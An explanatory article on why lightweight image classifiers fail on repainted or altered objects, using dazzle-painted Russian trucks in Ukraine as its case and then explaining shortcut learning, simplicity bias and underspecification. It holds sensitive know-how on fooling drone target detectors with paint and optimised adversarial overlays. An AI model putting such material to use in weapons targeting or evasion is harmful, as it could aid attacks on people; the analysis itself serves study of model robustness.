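# Brittleness of lightweight image classifiers to small surface changes, and whether larger models share it

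## What a lightweight image classifier is and what counts as a surface change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as truck, dog or coffee mug. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations, called parameters, are set by training on labelled pictures. A lightweight classifier is a network small enough to run on a phone, a camera or a drone. It usually has a few million parameters.

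Lightweight image classifiers do well on ordinary photographs, but they can fail on a familiar object after someone repaints it, sticks something on it or photographs it through fog, even though a person still recognises it at once. People disagree about whether a much larger model would fail on the same images. Striped trucks in Ukraine are a concrete example of the question.

### From pixels to a label

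ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015 that is still commonly used for comparison. Given a photograph of a truck, it chooses among the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. According to PyTorch's *resnet50* page, the current version shrinks the photograph and cuts out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. It rescales them to between 0 and 1, then adjusts each colour by a fixed average and spread.

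The first layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, seven by seven pixels in ResNet-50. The network lays a filter on one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. Sliding the filter across the whole picture gives a map of where that pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so its patterns are combinations of earlier ones. The first combinations are corners and stripes, and later layers respond to something like a wheel or a patch of fur. Training sets these patterns to whatever separates the labels in the training pictures, which may not be the part a person would point to.

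A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. Each layer then blends the numbers for each patch with those for the others. In both designs, the part of the model that turns the picture into a list of numbers is called the vision encoder.

The last layer turns the list into one score per label. A function called softmax then converts the scores z₁ to zₙ into positive numbers that add up to one:

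pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The classifier picks the label with the highest value. Suppose there are only three labels, and a photograph scores 5 for truck, 3 for bus and 1 for tent. Softmax converts these scores to 87, 12 and 2 per cent (rounded), so the answer is truck. If new paint lowers the truck score to 3 and raises the tent score to 4, the answer becomes tent, at 58 per cent.

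The formula's values always add up to one over the listed labels, so a plain classifier cannot return "none of these". A picture of something absent from the list still gets a label, sometimes with a high percentage. The percentage is a rescaled score, not a measured frequency of being right, and it can stay high on pictures that the network nearly always gets wrong.

### Classifying and detecting

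A classifier labels a picture as a whole, while a detector also finds the individual objects in it. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf describe a detector's output as a set of boxes, each with a position, a size, a score for whether it contains an object, and a probability for the class.

Ultralytics, the company behind the widely used YOLO ("you only look once") detectors, publishes separate networks for classification and detection. Its smallest current classifier takes 224-pixel images and chooses among 1,000 labels, while its smallest detector takes 640-pixel images and covers 80 kinds of object. Drones and security cameras mostly need detectors, because the objects they record can appear anywhere in the frame.

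A classifier that fails on a repainted truck returns a wrong label. A detector can also miss the truck entirely and return no box, so the rest of the system has no sign that a truck was there. Researchers grade detectors by mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false alarms and how well the boxes fit, so a score of 40.9 does not mean that the detector got 40.9 per cent of objects right. Evidence about classifiers is still relevant to detectors because both use the same kind of learned filters, but a classifier's numbers can't be applied to a detector.

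### How large the models are

The usual measure of size is the number of parameters. *MobileNetV4* (Qin, Leichner and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of networks for phones, the smallest of which takes 2.4 milliseconds per picture on a phone's main processor. ResNet-50 has roughly seven times as many parameters as that network. Vision transformers vary widely in size. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists versions of Meta's DINOv3 with 22 million, 86 million, 307 million and 7 billion parameters, so the smallest is smaller than ResNet-50. The table's accuracy figure for the largest version comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which left the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top.

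Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, are larger than these. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters meant to run on people's own hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much larger, according to the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Source |
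|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | nano-size detector | 2.4 million | not applicable | Ultralytics |
| YOLO26n-cls | nano-size classifier | 2.8 million | 71.4% | Ultralytics |
| MobileNetV4-Conv-S | phone classifier | 3.8 million | 73.8% | Qin and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | standard classifier | 25.6 million | 80.9% | PyTorch |
| DINOv3, largest | vision transformer | 7 billion | 88.4% | *DINOv3* |
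| Gemma 4 31B | vision-language model | 31 billion | not given | Google DeepMind |
| Kimi K3 | vision-language model | 2.8 trillion | not given | Hugging Face |

The totals for the last two overstate how much of the model is dedicated to processing images. Kimi K3's vision encoder has 401 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth of the model's total and far fewer than the largest DINOv3 has. Gemma 4 31B's encoder has 550 million. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and instead uses a single multiplication step with 35 million parameters to feed image patches into the language model. A model can therefore be hundreds of thousands of times larger than a phone classifier while its dedicated visual part is only about a hundred times larger than that classifier.

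Accuracy depends on training as well as size. PyTorch offers two versions of ResNet-50, both with 25,557,032 parameters. The version trained with the older recipe reaches 76.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and the one trained with the newer recipe reaches 80.9 per cent.

### Why devices carry small models

The first reason is delay. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) gives 20 pictures a second as the usual minimum for a drone that flies below 30 kilometres an hour. At 30 kilometres an hour, a drone taking 20 pictures a second moves about 40 centimetres between pictures. The paper's detector processes 24 pictures a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board common in robots.

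Heavier models are much slower on such hardware. In *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision*, Gomez Fernandez, Mendez-Rial and colleagues (2026) used a stronger Jetson board and timed a YOLOv8 detector at 10.6 milliseconds and Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free-text descriptions, at 1,083 milliseconds. The Grounding DINO images had about 2.3 times as many pixels, which explains only a small part of the hundredfold difference. With a delay of about one second, the drone would fly more than eight metres before it got a result.

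Models that write their answers use more time and energy with each word. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, ran a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters on small boards, including a Jetson. The Jetson's graphics processor produced about 26 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 40-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds, plus the time to process the image. At typical answer lengths, writing the answer also used far more energy than processing the image.

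Energy matters because the battery also has to keep the drone in the air. The LAF-YOLOv10 detector drew 11.4 watts. Memory is limited too. The ResNet-50 file takes up 98 megabytes, whereas Gemma 4 31B needs 64 gigabytes, or 19 after compression.

The alternative is to send pictures to a data centre, which costs money and needs a connection. In a single-run test by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, Kimi K3 at high reasoning effort took about 80 seconds and cost 3.5 cents per sample. At that price, classifying 20 pictures a second would cost about 2,500 dollars an hour, and each answer would arrive more than a minute late. Gomez Fernandez and colleagues note that factories keep the model on site for data security and because connections can be limited. Qin and colleagues add privacy as a reason to run models on phones. If an opponent jams a drone's radio link, the drone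 can use only the model on board.

Today's limits on small devices are not permanent. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a compact vision-language model for drones that produces one to three sentences about a scene in 150 to 165 milliseconds on a Jetson board. In *Training the AIs' Eyes*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Roboflow's chief executive, Joseph Nelson, estimated that abilities reach such devices about 18 months after they appear in the best cloud models. His estimate is a vendor's rule of thumb, but it still gives reason to expect these limits to change.

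### Training, test accuracy and unfamiliar pictures

Training starts with an image library, a set of labelled pictures of the objects the system must recognise. Military users call theirs a targeting library. The network begins with random parameters and computes softmax values for a batch of pictures. A loss function measures the error, usually as minus the logarithm of the softmax value for the correct label. In the truck example, the loss is 0.14 before the repainting and 1.55 after it. The training program calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

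Test accuracy is the share of pictures held back from training that the network classifies correctly. It is a fair estimate only of how well the network will do on other pictures from the same source.

The source can be narrow. Van Lier and colleagues, for example, used a library of videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup and an SUV, each driving in a circle 100 metres across at set distances from the cameras. They took a detector that already had general training and trained it further on these videos, a step called fine-tuning. Frames held back from such videos show the same vehicles on the same ground, so a perfect score on them would not establish how the detector would handle a pickup in another colour or a tank under a tarpaulin.

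Pictures unlike those a model was trained on are out of distribution. Even mild differences lower accuracy. The largest DINOv3 model scores 88.4 per cent on the usual ImageNet test but 81.4 on ImageNet-V2, a second set that researchers collected by imitating the original procedure, without trying to make the pictures harder. When the differences are larger, accuracy on the usual test is no longer much of a guide to how far a model's accuracy will fall. In the same comparison, an encoder called AIMv2 scores 87.9 per cent on the usual test, half a point below DINOv3. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in odd positions and settings, DINOv3 scores 79.0 and AIMv2 69.0.

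### Three kinds of surface change

A surface change alters an object's colour, pattern, texture or markings, or the pixels of its picture, without changing what the object is. The correct label is the one people would give, so if they still call the object a truck, the label is still "truck". These changes arise in three ways, and accuracy means something different for each.

**Natural degradation** lowers the quality of an image without anyone altering the object. Examples include fog in front of a doorbell camera, blur, and the grain in a dark photograph. Testers can simulate it with formulas that apply a fixed list of distortions, at several strengths, to ordinary test images. Accuracy under degradation is then the average over these conditions, which were chosen in advance.

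**A new appearance** is a change to the object or its surroundings that the camera records accurately. Examples include a delivery van painted in zebra stripes, a suitcase covered in stickers, and a bicycle half hidden by clutter. No formula generates every possible paint job, so testers need new photographs labelled by people. Accuracy is the share of those photographs that the model classifies correctly, and it applies only to that collection. The available collections only approximate repainted objects. Some consist of sketches and artistic renditions. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint as well as the setting, so a low score on it does not prove that a surface change caused the errors.

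An **optimised pattern** is computed by adjusting it step by step to push a model towards an error. The standard example is a stop sign with a sticker whose blotches have been tuned by a program to make a car's sign reader fail. van Lier and colleagues computed a faint overlay for whole video frames that changes no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. They used frames of vehicles at 1,500 metres and had full access to the detector's parameters. At the other distances, the overlay cut the detector's mean average precision by more than 95 per cent in the median case.

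Accuracy against optimised patterns is a worst-case measure, in which a picture counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pattern within a stated limit. Testers cannot try every pattern, so they report accuracy under the strongest attack they found, and a better attack can only lower the figure. The figure cannot be interpreted without knowing the limit and how much the attacker knew about the model.

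Mixing up the three leads to bad inferences. A network may withstand a thousand samples of random noise and fail on one computed pattern of the same strength, which is why van Lier and colleagues included random noise and a shuffled copy of their own pattern as controls. A model that copes better with degraded pictures may also cope worse with new appearances. *DINOv3* reports that the older DINOv2 encoder handles corruptions such as fog and blur better than SigLIP 2 (24.1 against 30.0 on an error scale where lower is better), but scores lower on ObjectNet, which tests unfamiliar settings (66.4 per cent against 78.6).

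Whether a surface change counts as an attack or a new appearance depends on how it was made, not on its name or look. Despite its name, the popular test set ImageNet-Adversarial contains natural photographs that researchers selected for being difficult, with no computed patterns. A sticker designed by an optimisation program is an attack, while a sticker of the same size from a souvenir shop is a new appearance. The stripes on a truck in Ukraine are also a new appearance, unless somebody computed them against a particular detector.

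## Striped trucks in Ukraine and the argument that a larger model would fail too

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks in loud striped paint began to circulate on Telegram and X. The trucks were KamAZ and Ural models, heavy cargo vehicles like those that supply Russian forces in Ukraine. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The dark parts may be black paint or the truck's standard dark green.

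Ukraine was attacking Russian supply traffic heavily at the time. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported drone strikes up to 200 kilometres behind the front, some by the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs 6,000 dollars. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites an open-source research project that counted more than 60 trucks burned on two southern highways in three weeks of May.

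Pro-Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse drones that use artificial intelligence to find or follow targets, and one blogger named the Hornet as an example. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, said the purpose was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting", according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), Modern Ghana's reprint of a France 24 report.

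### An old pattern with a new way of working

The pattern resembles dazzle paint, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. A torpedo takes time to arrive, so the submarine's crew had to aim where the ship would be. They estimated its speed and heading through a periscope, from cues such as the height of the masts and the angle of the bow. Bold intersecting shapes left the ship visible but made these cues harder to read, so the crew was more likely to aim at the wrong spot.

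That mechanism does not carry over to trucks. Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (2026), objected that recognition software does not rely on the visual measurements of distance and movement that naval gunners used. If the stripes work against a detector, they must do so in some other way.

The experts who expect an effect say the paint makes the trucks unfamiliar to the detector. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate labels with features such as colours, patterns, textures and gradients. Green paint and the "Z" that marks many Russian vehicles would be obvious cues to learn. If the drone's database lacks the dazzle patterns, De Cubber said, they would "certainly have an effect on the performance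 of the detector". Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from UT Austin's Radionavigation Laboratory, calls this reliance on very specific features "brittleness". It summarises an article in The Economist for which Humphreys was interviewed.

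De Cubber and Humphreys were reasoning from how such detectors generally work. Neither described a test of a Ukrainian detector on a striped truck, and "an effect" could mean anything from a slightly lower score to a complete miss.

### Reasons to doubt the paint

The paint makes a truck more conspicuous to people. Humphreys said that a human can easily detect the disguise, and Newdick concluded that the paint helps only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. The Russian blogger Kirill Fedorov made the same point about manually controlled drones.

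Many drones also carry thermal cameras, which record heat from engines and bodies, so a visual pattern may not show up at all. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if thermal imaging is the main way of detecting vehicles. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said the outcome depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

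The stripes could even become a liability because, as Newdick noted, nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so Ukraine could train a drone to look for the pattern. Humphreys expected any single paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles and the Russians would then change the paint. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics. Blais (2026), in *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn*, put the average time to a countermeasure at six weeks for new battlefield technology in Ukraine generally. Marijan warned that a detector trained too heavily on stripes might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

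Ukrainian commanders dismissed the stripes. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who leads a drone regiment, said on 3 June that his forces would hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). A commander has good reason to say this in public whether or not the paint works. His claim could also be true even if the stripes fool the software, because a pilot who sees a striped truck can attack it without a classifier.

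### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers with old tyres laid across their wings and the top of the fuselage. Observers guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored image of the target.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI and data. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark is evidence that some models have this weakness, since she was in a position to know. It is weaker evidence of what the Russians intended, though Newdick treats it as confirmation. Moore named no models and gave no error rates, and her remark does not establish that any missile missed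 a bomber because of tyres. Tyres also hide part of the aircraft and add objects to it, so the example involves more than a change of colour or pattern.

According to Newdick, Moore also thought the opposing side's programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time teaching models to handle one pattern and gain very little once a new one appeared.

### What nobody has measured

None of the Russian, Ukrainian or Western accounts of the trucks gives detection rates with and without the paint. A useful test would be to film striped and plain KamAZ trucks from the same heights and distances, in the same light, run one detector on all the footage, and compare how often it detected each kind. Ukraine's developers may have such figures, but they have not released them.

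Counting destroyed trucks would not fill this gap in the evidence, because a person may have spotted the striped trucks that burned, and those that survived may have taken quieter roads. Nearly five months after the first pictures, Maurin (2026) argued in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that armies should aim their deception at the enemy's automated classifiers as well as at commanders. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has both experience and a commercial interest. He still called the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

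### How much recognition happens on board

The paint can matter only where software recognises the target, and in 2025 it rarely did. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. "Machine vision" usually meant that an operator picked a target and the drone stored its image and followed it, even after losing the radio link. This worked unevenly. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, although guidance in the last phase of flight normally worked on longer-range, fixed-wing drones.

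A few systems did more, including the Russian V2U drone, which searches for and selects targets by itself with a Jetson Orin computer, according to a Ukrainian intelligence teardown cited in flyingpenguin's *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*, a post on a commentator's blog. Ukrainian analysts reported that the drone could not tell military equipment from a civilian bus, and that one V2U struck a public toilet. These errors are false positives, the opposite of failing to recognize a truck.

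More recent accounts still describe a human role. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (July 2026) states that every drone needs at least one operator because drones use only elements of machine vision. That is too sweeping if the reports on the V2U are right. *How to hide from killer drones*, a news aggregator page on Feedbagel, also lists an Ars Technica story about a one-time battlefield test in which Ukrainian drones attacked Russian soldiers without human input. Such cases seem to be exceptions. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

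The Hornet falls in between. Its software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone then dives on its own. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* adds that operators can confirm or adjust targets the drone has identified. In videos described in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a red square appears around a truck before the drone dives.

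Stripes should interfere more with flagging a truck than with following one. Flagging depends on the image library, so an unfamiliar pattern could keep the red square from appearing. Following a selected truck depends mainly on the view the drone has just stored, which already includes the stripes. This fits Newdick's reading that the paint is meant for the search phase. A missed flag matters little if the operator is watching the video closely, but more if one person supervises several drones and looks mainly at what the software marks.

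### The argument about larger models

De Cubber and Humphreys were talking about the detectors that drones carry now. It is tempting to go further and conclude that a much larger model would do no better. None of the experts quoted above went that far. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model recognises objects by what it learned from its image library.
2. The library contains no pictures of the object in its altered appearance.
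3. A larger reasoning model trained on the same library has no such pictures either.
4. Therefore the larger model fails in the same places as the small one.

The experts' statements support the first two premises, at least for a new paint scheme, but the step from those premises to the conclusion is weak. A picture's absence from the training set does not by itself cause an error. ResNet-50 correctly classifies about four in five photographs in a proper accuracy test, even though none of them were in its training set. To fail on the striped truck, a model must also rely on something that the paint changed.

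Suppose a model's training pictures show only green army trucks and white vans. The model could separate them by colour or by shape, since the trucks have a cab in front of an open cargo bed and the vans are closed boxes. Both rules give perfect scores on the training pictures and on held-back pictures from the same source, but only the colour rule fails when someone paints a truck in stripes. Which rule a model learns can depend on its design, size and training method as well as on the pictures.

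So the argument needs a further premise, that a larger model would learn the same fragile rule as the small one. This is plausible, because if green separates the two labels perfectly, the loss function does not penalise a model of any size for using green. But a model with more capacity might learn both colour and shape, and could then still use shape when the colour changes. In the newsletter Trench Art, David Axe reports that AI-assisted drones of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps can pick out the shapes of vehicles in poor visibility. This hints that some small systems already use shape, but it isn't evidence that they can handle stripes, which also break up the contours inside a truck's outline.

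Humphreys's remark about people is also a problem for the argument. Someone who has never seen a striped truck recognises one immediately, so a missing example does not guarantee failure. A defender could fairly reply that this person has seen thousands of other trucks, in many colours, and plenty of other painted objects. But then the failure would come from the narrowness of the library, and a larger model trained on more varied images might not fail.

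De Cubber said that targeting systems must stay tightly constrained, because after training one on military buses, "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses". Civilian and military vehicles share the roads that the Hornet patrols. Colour may be one of the few visible differences between an army truck and a civilian one of the same make, which would make it a legitimate cue. A model that ignored paint would find more striped trucks but might also flag more civilian ones. To show that a larger model does better, a test would have to count both the military trucks it misses and the civilian trucks it wrongly flags.

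Even with the missing premise supplied, the argument can mean several different things. Three ambiguities decide whether it holds.

### The same failure rate or the same images

"Fails in the same places" could mean that both models fail equally often, or that they fail on the same pictures. Suppose a small model and a large model each miss 40 of 100 photographs of striped trucks. If their errors were unrelated, the large model would miss about 40 per cent of the small one's 40, so about 16 photographs would be missed by both. If both miss the same 40, they do fail in the same places. "Error consistency" is the term researchers use for overlap beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce.

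If the two models' errors are unrelated, using the large model as a second check would recover 24 of the 40 missed trucks. It would recover none if the errors are identical, and one successful paint scheme would then work against both systems.

The two readings can also differ in the opposite direction. If the large model missed only 10 trucks, all of them among the 40 that the small model missed, it would be true that the large model fails only where the small one does. But it would still have found 30 trucks that the small model missed, so the overlap would be a poor reason to call size useless.

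### Trained only on the library, or also on it

The third premise holds for a large model trained only on the targeting library. But developers first train large vision-language models on vast collections of pictures and text, and a military user would then fine-tune them on the library. The earlier training may have included pictures of zebras, painted lorries and dazzle ships, so the altered truck could resemble things the model has already learned about even if it is missing from the library.

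The only reported trial of large models on these trucks is informal, and its result goes against the argument that a larger model would fail too. According to Charter 97, the pro-war Russian channel Two Majors showed pictures of the painted trucks to Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and all three identified both the truck and the use of camouflage. The channel had no obvious motive to make its own army's paint look useless. But the account omits the number of pictures and the wording of the questions, and it does not establish that the pictures resembled a drone's view from 200 metres up. The trial also included no small detector for comparison. The channel asserted, without reporting a test, that the Hornet's more primitive vision would easily recognise the trucks too. At most, the trial suggests that some large, broadly trained systems can recognise a striped KamAZ in a reasonably clear picture.

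The small detector, too, may have learned from data outside the library. Van Lier and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a detector that already had general training. A fair comparison therefore requires reporting what each model was trained on before the library and how much of that learning it retained after fine-tuning.

### Recognising at a glance or reasoning

A large model can answer without intermediate steps, much as a classifier does, if the user asks for one word. A reasoning model can instead write out the steps. It might list three axles, a cab, a cargo bed and a road, add that the stripes continue across the tyres, and conclude that the object is a painted truck. The answers that Two Majors reported were somewhat like this, since they named the vehicle and its camouflage separately. A plain classifier can't do so because it outputs only one label.

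The argument is about a reasoning model, but its premises cover only what the model learned from pictures. They leave out what it could infer from parts it still recognises, such as wheels. If the vision encoder's output retains no information about the wheels, the model's written reasoning has no reliable basis for that inference. And if a small detector searches the video first and sends only the objects it flags to a larger model, the larger model never receives a striped truck that the detector misses.

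## How a classifier comes to depend on paint and texture

The argument that a larger model would also fail on the striped trucks holds only if the larger model learns the same fragile rule as a small one. The rule a network learns depends on how training chooses among the cues in the library, and the training program compares those cues only by the loss.

### Why training rewards any cue that works

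In the library of green army trucks and white vans, the softmax value for "truck" is about 0.5 on every picture before training. A filter that responds to green gives larger values on the trucks than on the vans. Increasing the weight between this filter and the truck score lowers the loss on nearly every picture, so the training program keeps increasing it. This calculation doesn't involve what makes a truck a truck, so a filter that responds to mud on the road would gain weight in the same way if mud appeared only in the truck videos.

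The first useful cue also slows the learning of the others. With the usual loss, the push on the correct label's score equals one minus that label's softmax value. The push starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once green has raised the softmax value to 0.99, so filters that could detect a cab or a cargo bed then learn from a signal fifty times weaker. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

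"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a rule that works on held-back pictures from the same source as the training pictures but fails on pictures that differ systematically. In its smallest example, a three-layer network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-back pictures with the same pattern. When the stars and moons moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. A person would go by shape, but the other two rules fit the training pictures just as well. A network's design can rule out a particular shortcut, however. A network built from sliding filters could not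 have used position in this way.

Networks can also learn to rely on incidental cues in real image collections. A network trained on photos in which nearly all the cows stand on grass can fail to recognise a cow at the beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

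Geirhos and colleagues also argue that shortcuts do not disappear simply because a data set grows by orders of magnitude. A thousand more videos of green trucks would only strengthen the rule about green. To weaken that rule, the library needs pictures that break the link between paint and label, which even a large collection may lack.

### When paint and outline disagree

Real cues are rarely perfect, but the best way to combine them can be calculated. Suppose that half the pictures in a library show trucks and half show other things, and that the paint indicates the right label in 98 per cent of the pictures and the outline in 90 per cent. Suppose also that the cues are independent within each label, so that a misleading outline is equally common whether or not the paint misleads.

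Consider a picture whose outline points to "truck" and whose paint points to "not truck". In a library of 10,000 pictures, 5,000 show trucks, and 90 of those combine a correct outline with misleading paint (5,000 × 0.90 × 0.02). Among the 5,000 other pictures, 490 combine a misleading outline with correct paint (5,000 × 0.10 × 0.98). So 90 of the 580 pictures with this conflict show trucks. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

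odds of "truck" = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.02 / 0.98) = 9/49 ≈ 0.18

probability of "truck" = 9 / (9 + 49) ≈ 0.155

Minimizing the loss moves a model's output towards this value. On those 580 pictures, a model that outputs 0.155 has an average loss of 0.43, while one that relies on the outline and outputs 0.86 averages 1.67.

Suppose someone now repaints the trucks so that their paint always points to "not truck". The model gives 0.155 for a truck with a clear outline and even less for the rest, so it misses every one. But 0.155 is the best estimate that can be drawn from the library, and nothing in the library would lead a larger model fitted to the same two cues to a different one.

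Suppose instead that the library varied the paint so much that it pointed to the right label only 60 per cent of the time. The odds for the same picture become 9 × (0.40 / 0.60) = 6, and the probability of "truck" is about 0.86. This model correctly labels the nine in ten repainted trucks whose outline is clear, but because it now follows the outline, it is right on 90 per cent of ordinary pictures instead of 98. The answer switches at the point where paint and outline are equally reliable, so adding a few odd paint jobs to the library would not change it.

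The 90 per cent figure used for the outline depends partly on the model. If a more capable network trained on the same library read the outline correctly 99 per cent of the time, the odds would be 99/49 and the probability of "truck" about 0.67. A larger model might therefore do better by reading the outline more accurately, though nothing in the library would train it to discount the paint.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues use the term "structural failures" for cases like the 98-per-cent library, because the rule that scores best on the library has to include the misleading cue. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so a network that ignored it would have scored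 worse. If a failure is structural, two networks trained in the same way should show the same defect, and the argument about larger models depends on this.

### When the library leaves the choice open

The formula is undefined if both cues are right in every picture, as with the green trucks and white vans, because it then divides zero by zero. D'Amour and colleagues call training on such a library underspecified because it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out pictures but behave differently elsewhere. Which cue the model uses then depends on something other than the library.

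One influence is a tendency to rely on simple cues, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels. A simple cue separates them at a single threshold, while a more complex one might alternate between the labels in five bands, which takes four thresholds.

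In their test with images, the researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. Four networks, including ResNet-50 and the phone network MobileNetV2, reached 100 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the photographs among the images, but fell to chance when they shuffled the digits. The networks did not use the cars and trucks at all, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell them apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs. The networks' confidence also stayed high when the photograph contradicted the digit.

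Networks can prefer simple cues even when complex ones are more accurate. Shah and colleagues trained networks on an artificial data set without images, in which a simple cue was right 95 per cent of the time and several complex cues were always right. The networks followed the simple cue and scored about 95 per cent. When the simple cue was removed, the same networks learned the complex cues and scored 100 per cent. The two-cue calculation would predict a better result, since a model that made the best use of the data would have followed the perfect cues. A network can therefore depend on paint more than its training images justify. Tripling the width of the networks made no difference, and neither did combining several separately trained ones.

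These tests are deliberately extreme. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for the behaviour they show comes from partly artificial data, because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature" in ordinary pictures. Digits are also much easier to tell apart than most paint schemes. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises later work in which a network's choice of cue depends on how reliably the cue predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. In a narrow library, green paint would be both reliable and easy to extract.

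Networks can also learn to use complex cues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-photograph images with a method that treats the top-ranked components of what a network learns as its most important features. Networks trained this way did use the photographs, so a change in training procedure can lead a network to learn a different rule from the same images. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), a preference for simple cues generally helps networks handle new pictures, though the best amount of it varies by task.

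*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference as a trade-off. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, so it is worth using only if it saves more bits than that in describing the labels. Suppose, for illustration, that a paint rule takes 100 bits and is right 98 per cent of the time, while an outline rule takes 10,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the paint rule's errors takes about 0.14 bits per picture, so the outline rule uses fewer bits in total after about 70,000 pictures. If the paint rule is also always right, the outline rule uses more bits however many pictures there are.

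This refines the claim that more data rarely removes shortcuts, since more pictures can help if some of them are exceptions to the shortcut. Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which extra data makes a complex but unreliable cue worth learning. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched between cues in the same order as an ideal compressor.

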